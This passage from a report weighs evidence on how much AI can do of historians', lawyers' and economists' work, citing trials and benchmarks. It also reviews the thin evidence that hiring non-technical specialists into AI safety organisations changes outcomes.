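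These objections show that the score cannot measure how much of a historian's job AI can do. But Campbell sometimes attacks a stronger claim than the researchers made. He says they concluded that AI could perform 91% of a historian's job with 85% accuracy, but a coverage of 0.91 means only that people often used Copilot for the broad kinds of activity that make up most of the job. The researchers had warned against inferring job losses from the score. Their revised paper has a more cautious title and gives physical tasks less weight when scoring what the chatbot itself did, which may address a little of his complaint about archives. His defence of historians' special skills is also partly out of date. He includes reading old handwriting, which by late 2025 the best models could do about as accurately as a commercial transcription service on some English records.

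Campbell is probably right to worry about who will do history with these tools. He describes a recent paper in *Nature* in which epidemiologists, mathematicians and economists studied the Great Fear, a wave of panic in rural France in 1789. They used ChatGPT to extract data from a 1932 book by the historian Georges Lefebvre, then modelled the spread of rumours like the spread of a disease. No living historian took part. ChatGPT saved the researchers a lot of reading, but they still depended on the years Lefebvre had spent in the archives.

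Although the ranking did not measure historians' actual work, it may well understate what AI can do for them today. The Copilot data are more than two years old, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2024.

### Law and economics

Experiments that give people realistic work are more informative. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 127 law students did six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources before it answers. Both AI tools made the students more productive on most tasks, with significant gains of 34% to 140%, and improved the quality of some of the work. But o1-preview introduced some invented material, while students using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as those with no AI. The tasks resembled a junior lawyer's work, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing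 a complaint, and did not include deciding what a new law on AI should say.

AI did much worse when working alone. APEX-Agents, a test released in January 2026 by Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert work, gave models long assignments written by corporate lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants. The best model completed about 24% of them on its first attempt. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure is out of date. Mercor also has a commercial interest in tests that show a need for more expert data.

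For economists, one of the closest measurements is a 2025 study by Abel Brodeur and colleagues on reproducing published results in quantitative social science. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams that worked without AI, with its help, or with instructions to let it lead. AI help did not raise the success rate, and the teams led by AI did much worse. Teams without AI also found more of the serious errors in the original papers. The study used ChatGPT as it was in 2024, so results with current models could be very different. Finding errors is still a good measure, because an error in a published model, like the mismatched units in Jones's draft, can change the advice governments receive.

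These results suggest that AI is taking over drafting, summarising and routine calculation sooner than choosing the question or doing the final check. This is awkward for young specialists, who usually learn to check work by first doing a lot of routine work themselves.

### Do the hires change anything?

Organisations that train or employ non-technical specialists have published very little evidence that doing so changed an outcome. The most striking case in the 2026 interviews is a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety, learned enough in weeks and then had "a very significant impact on the organisation's efficiency". This anonymous account comes from the person's employer and includes no figures, and it was reported by interviewers who hoped employers would hire more such people.

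The report on the 27 Generator residents has the same limitation. The residents describe their own projects, which include a management course, a weekend for 40 leading debaters and a directory of job candidates, so the report records only activity. The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents within a year of the programme's end, and nobody can judge that until August 2027. The American Historical Association has held more than 50 briefings on Capitol Hill since 2005. Coopersmith and Daemmrich take the number and quality of the congressional staff's questions as a sign of serious interest, but they do not say that any briefing changed a vote.

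A specialist's contribution is easier to trace when it leaves a document. Francis Boyle drafted a law that Congress passed, and Barry's criticism made Markel's team rerun their analysis with a different date for Chicago. Without Boyle, though, someone else might have drafted a similar law a year later. Nobody hired Barry to check the study, so his case is better evidence for letting outsiders see the data than for creating a post.

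Training programmes could produce better evidence without much trouble. The Generator Residency had to reject some applicants who were nearly as good as the people it accepted. If the organisers followed both groups for several years, they could see whether the residency had changed anyone's career, though not whether it had made AI safer. One of the residents has been building a shared directory of applicants to AI safety programmes, with their consent, and it could supply much of the data.
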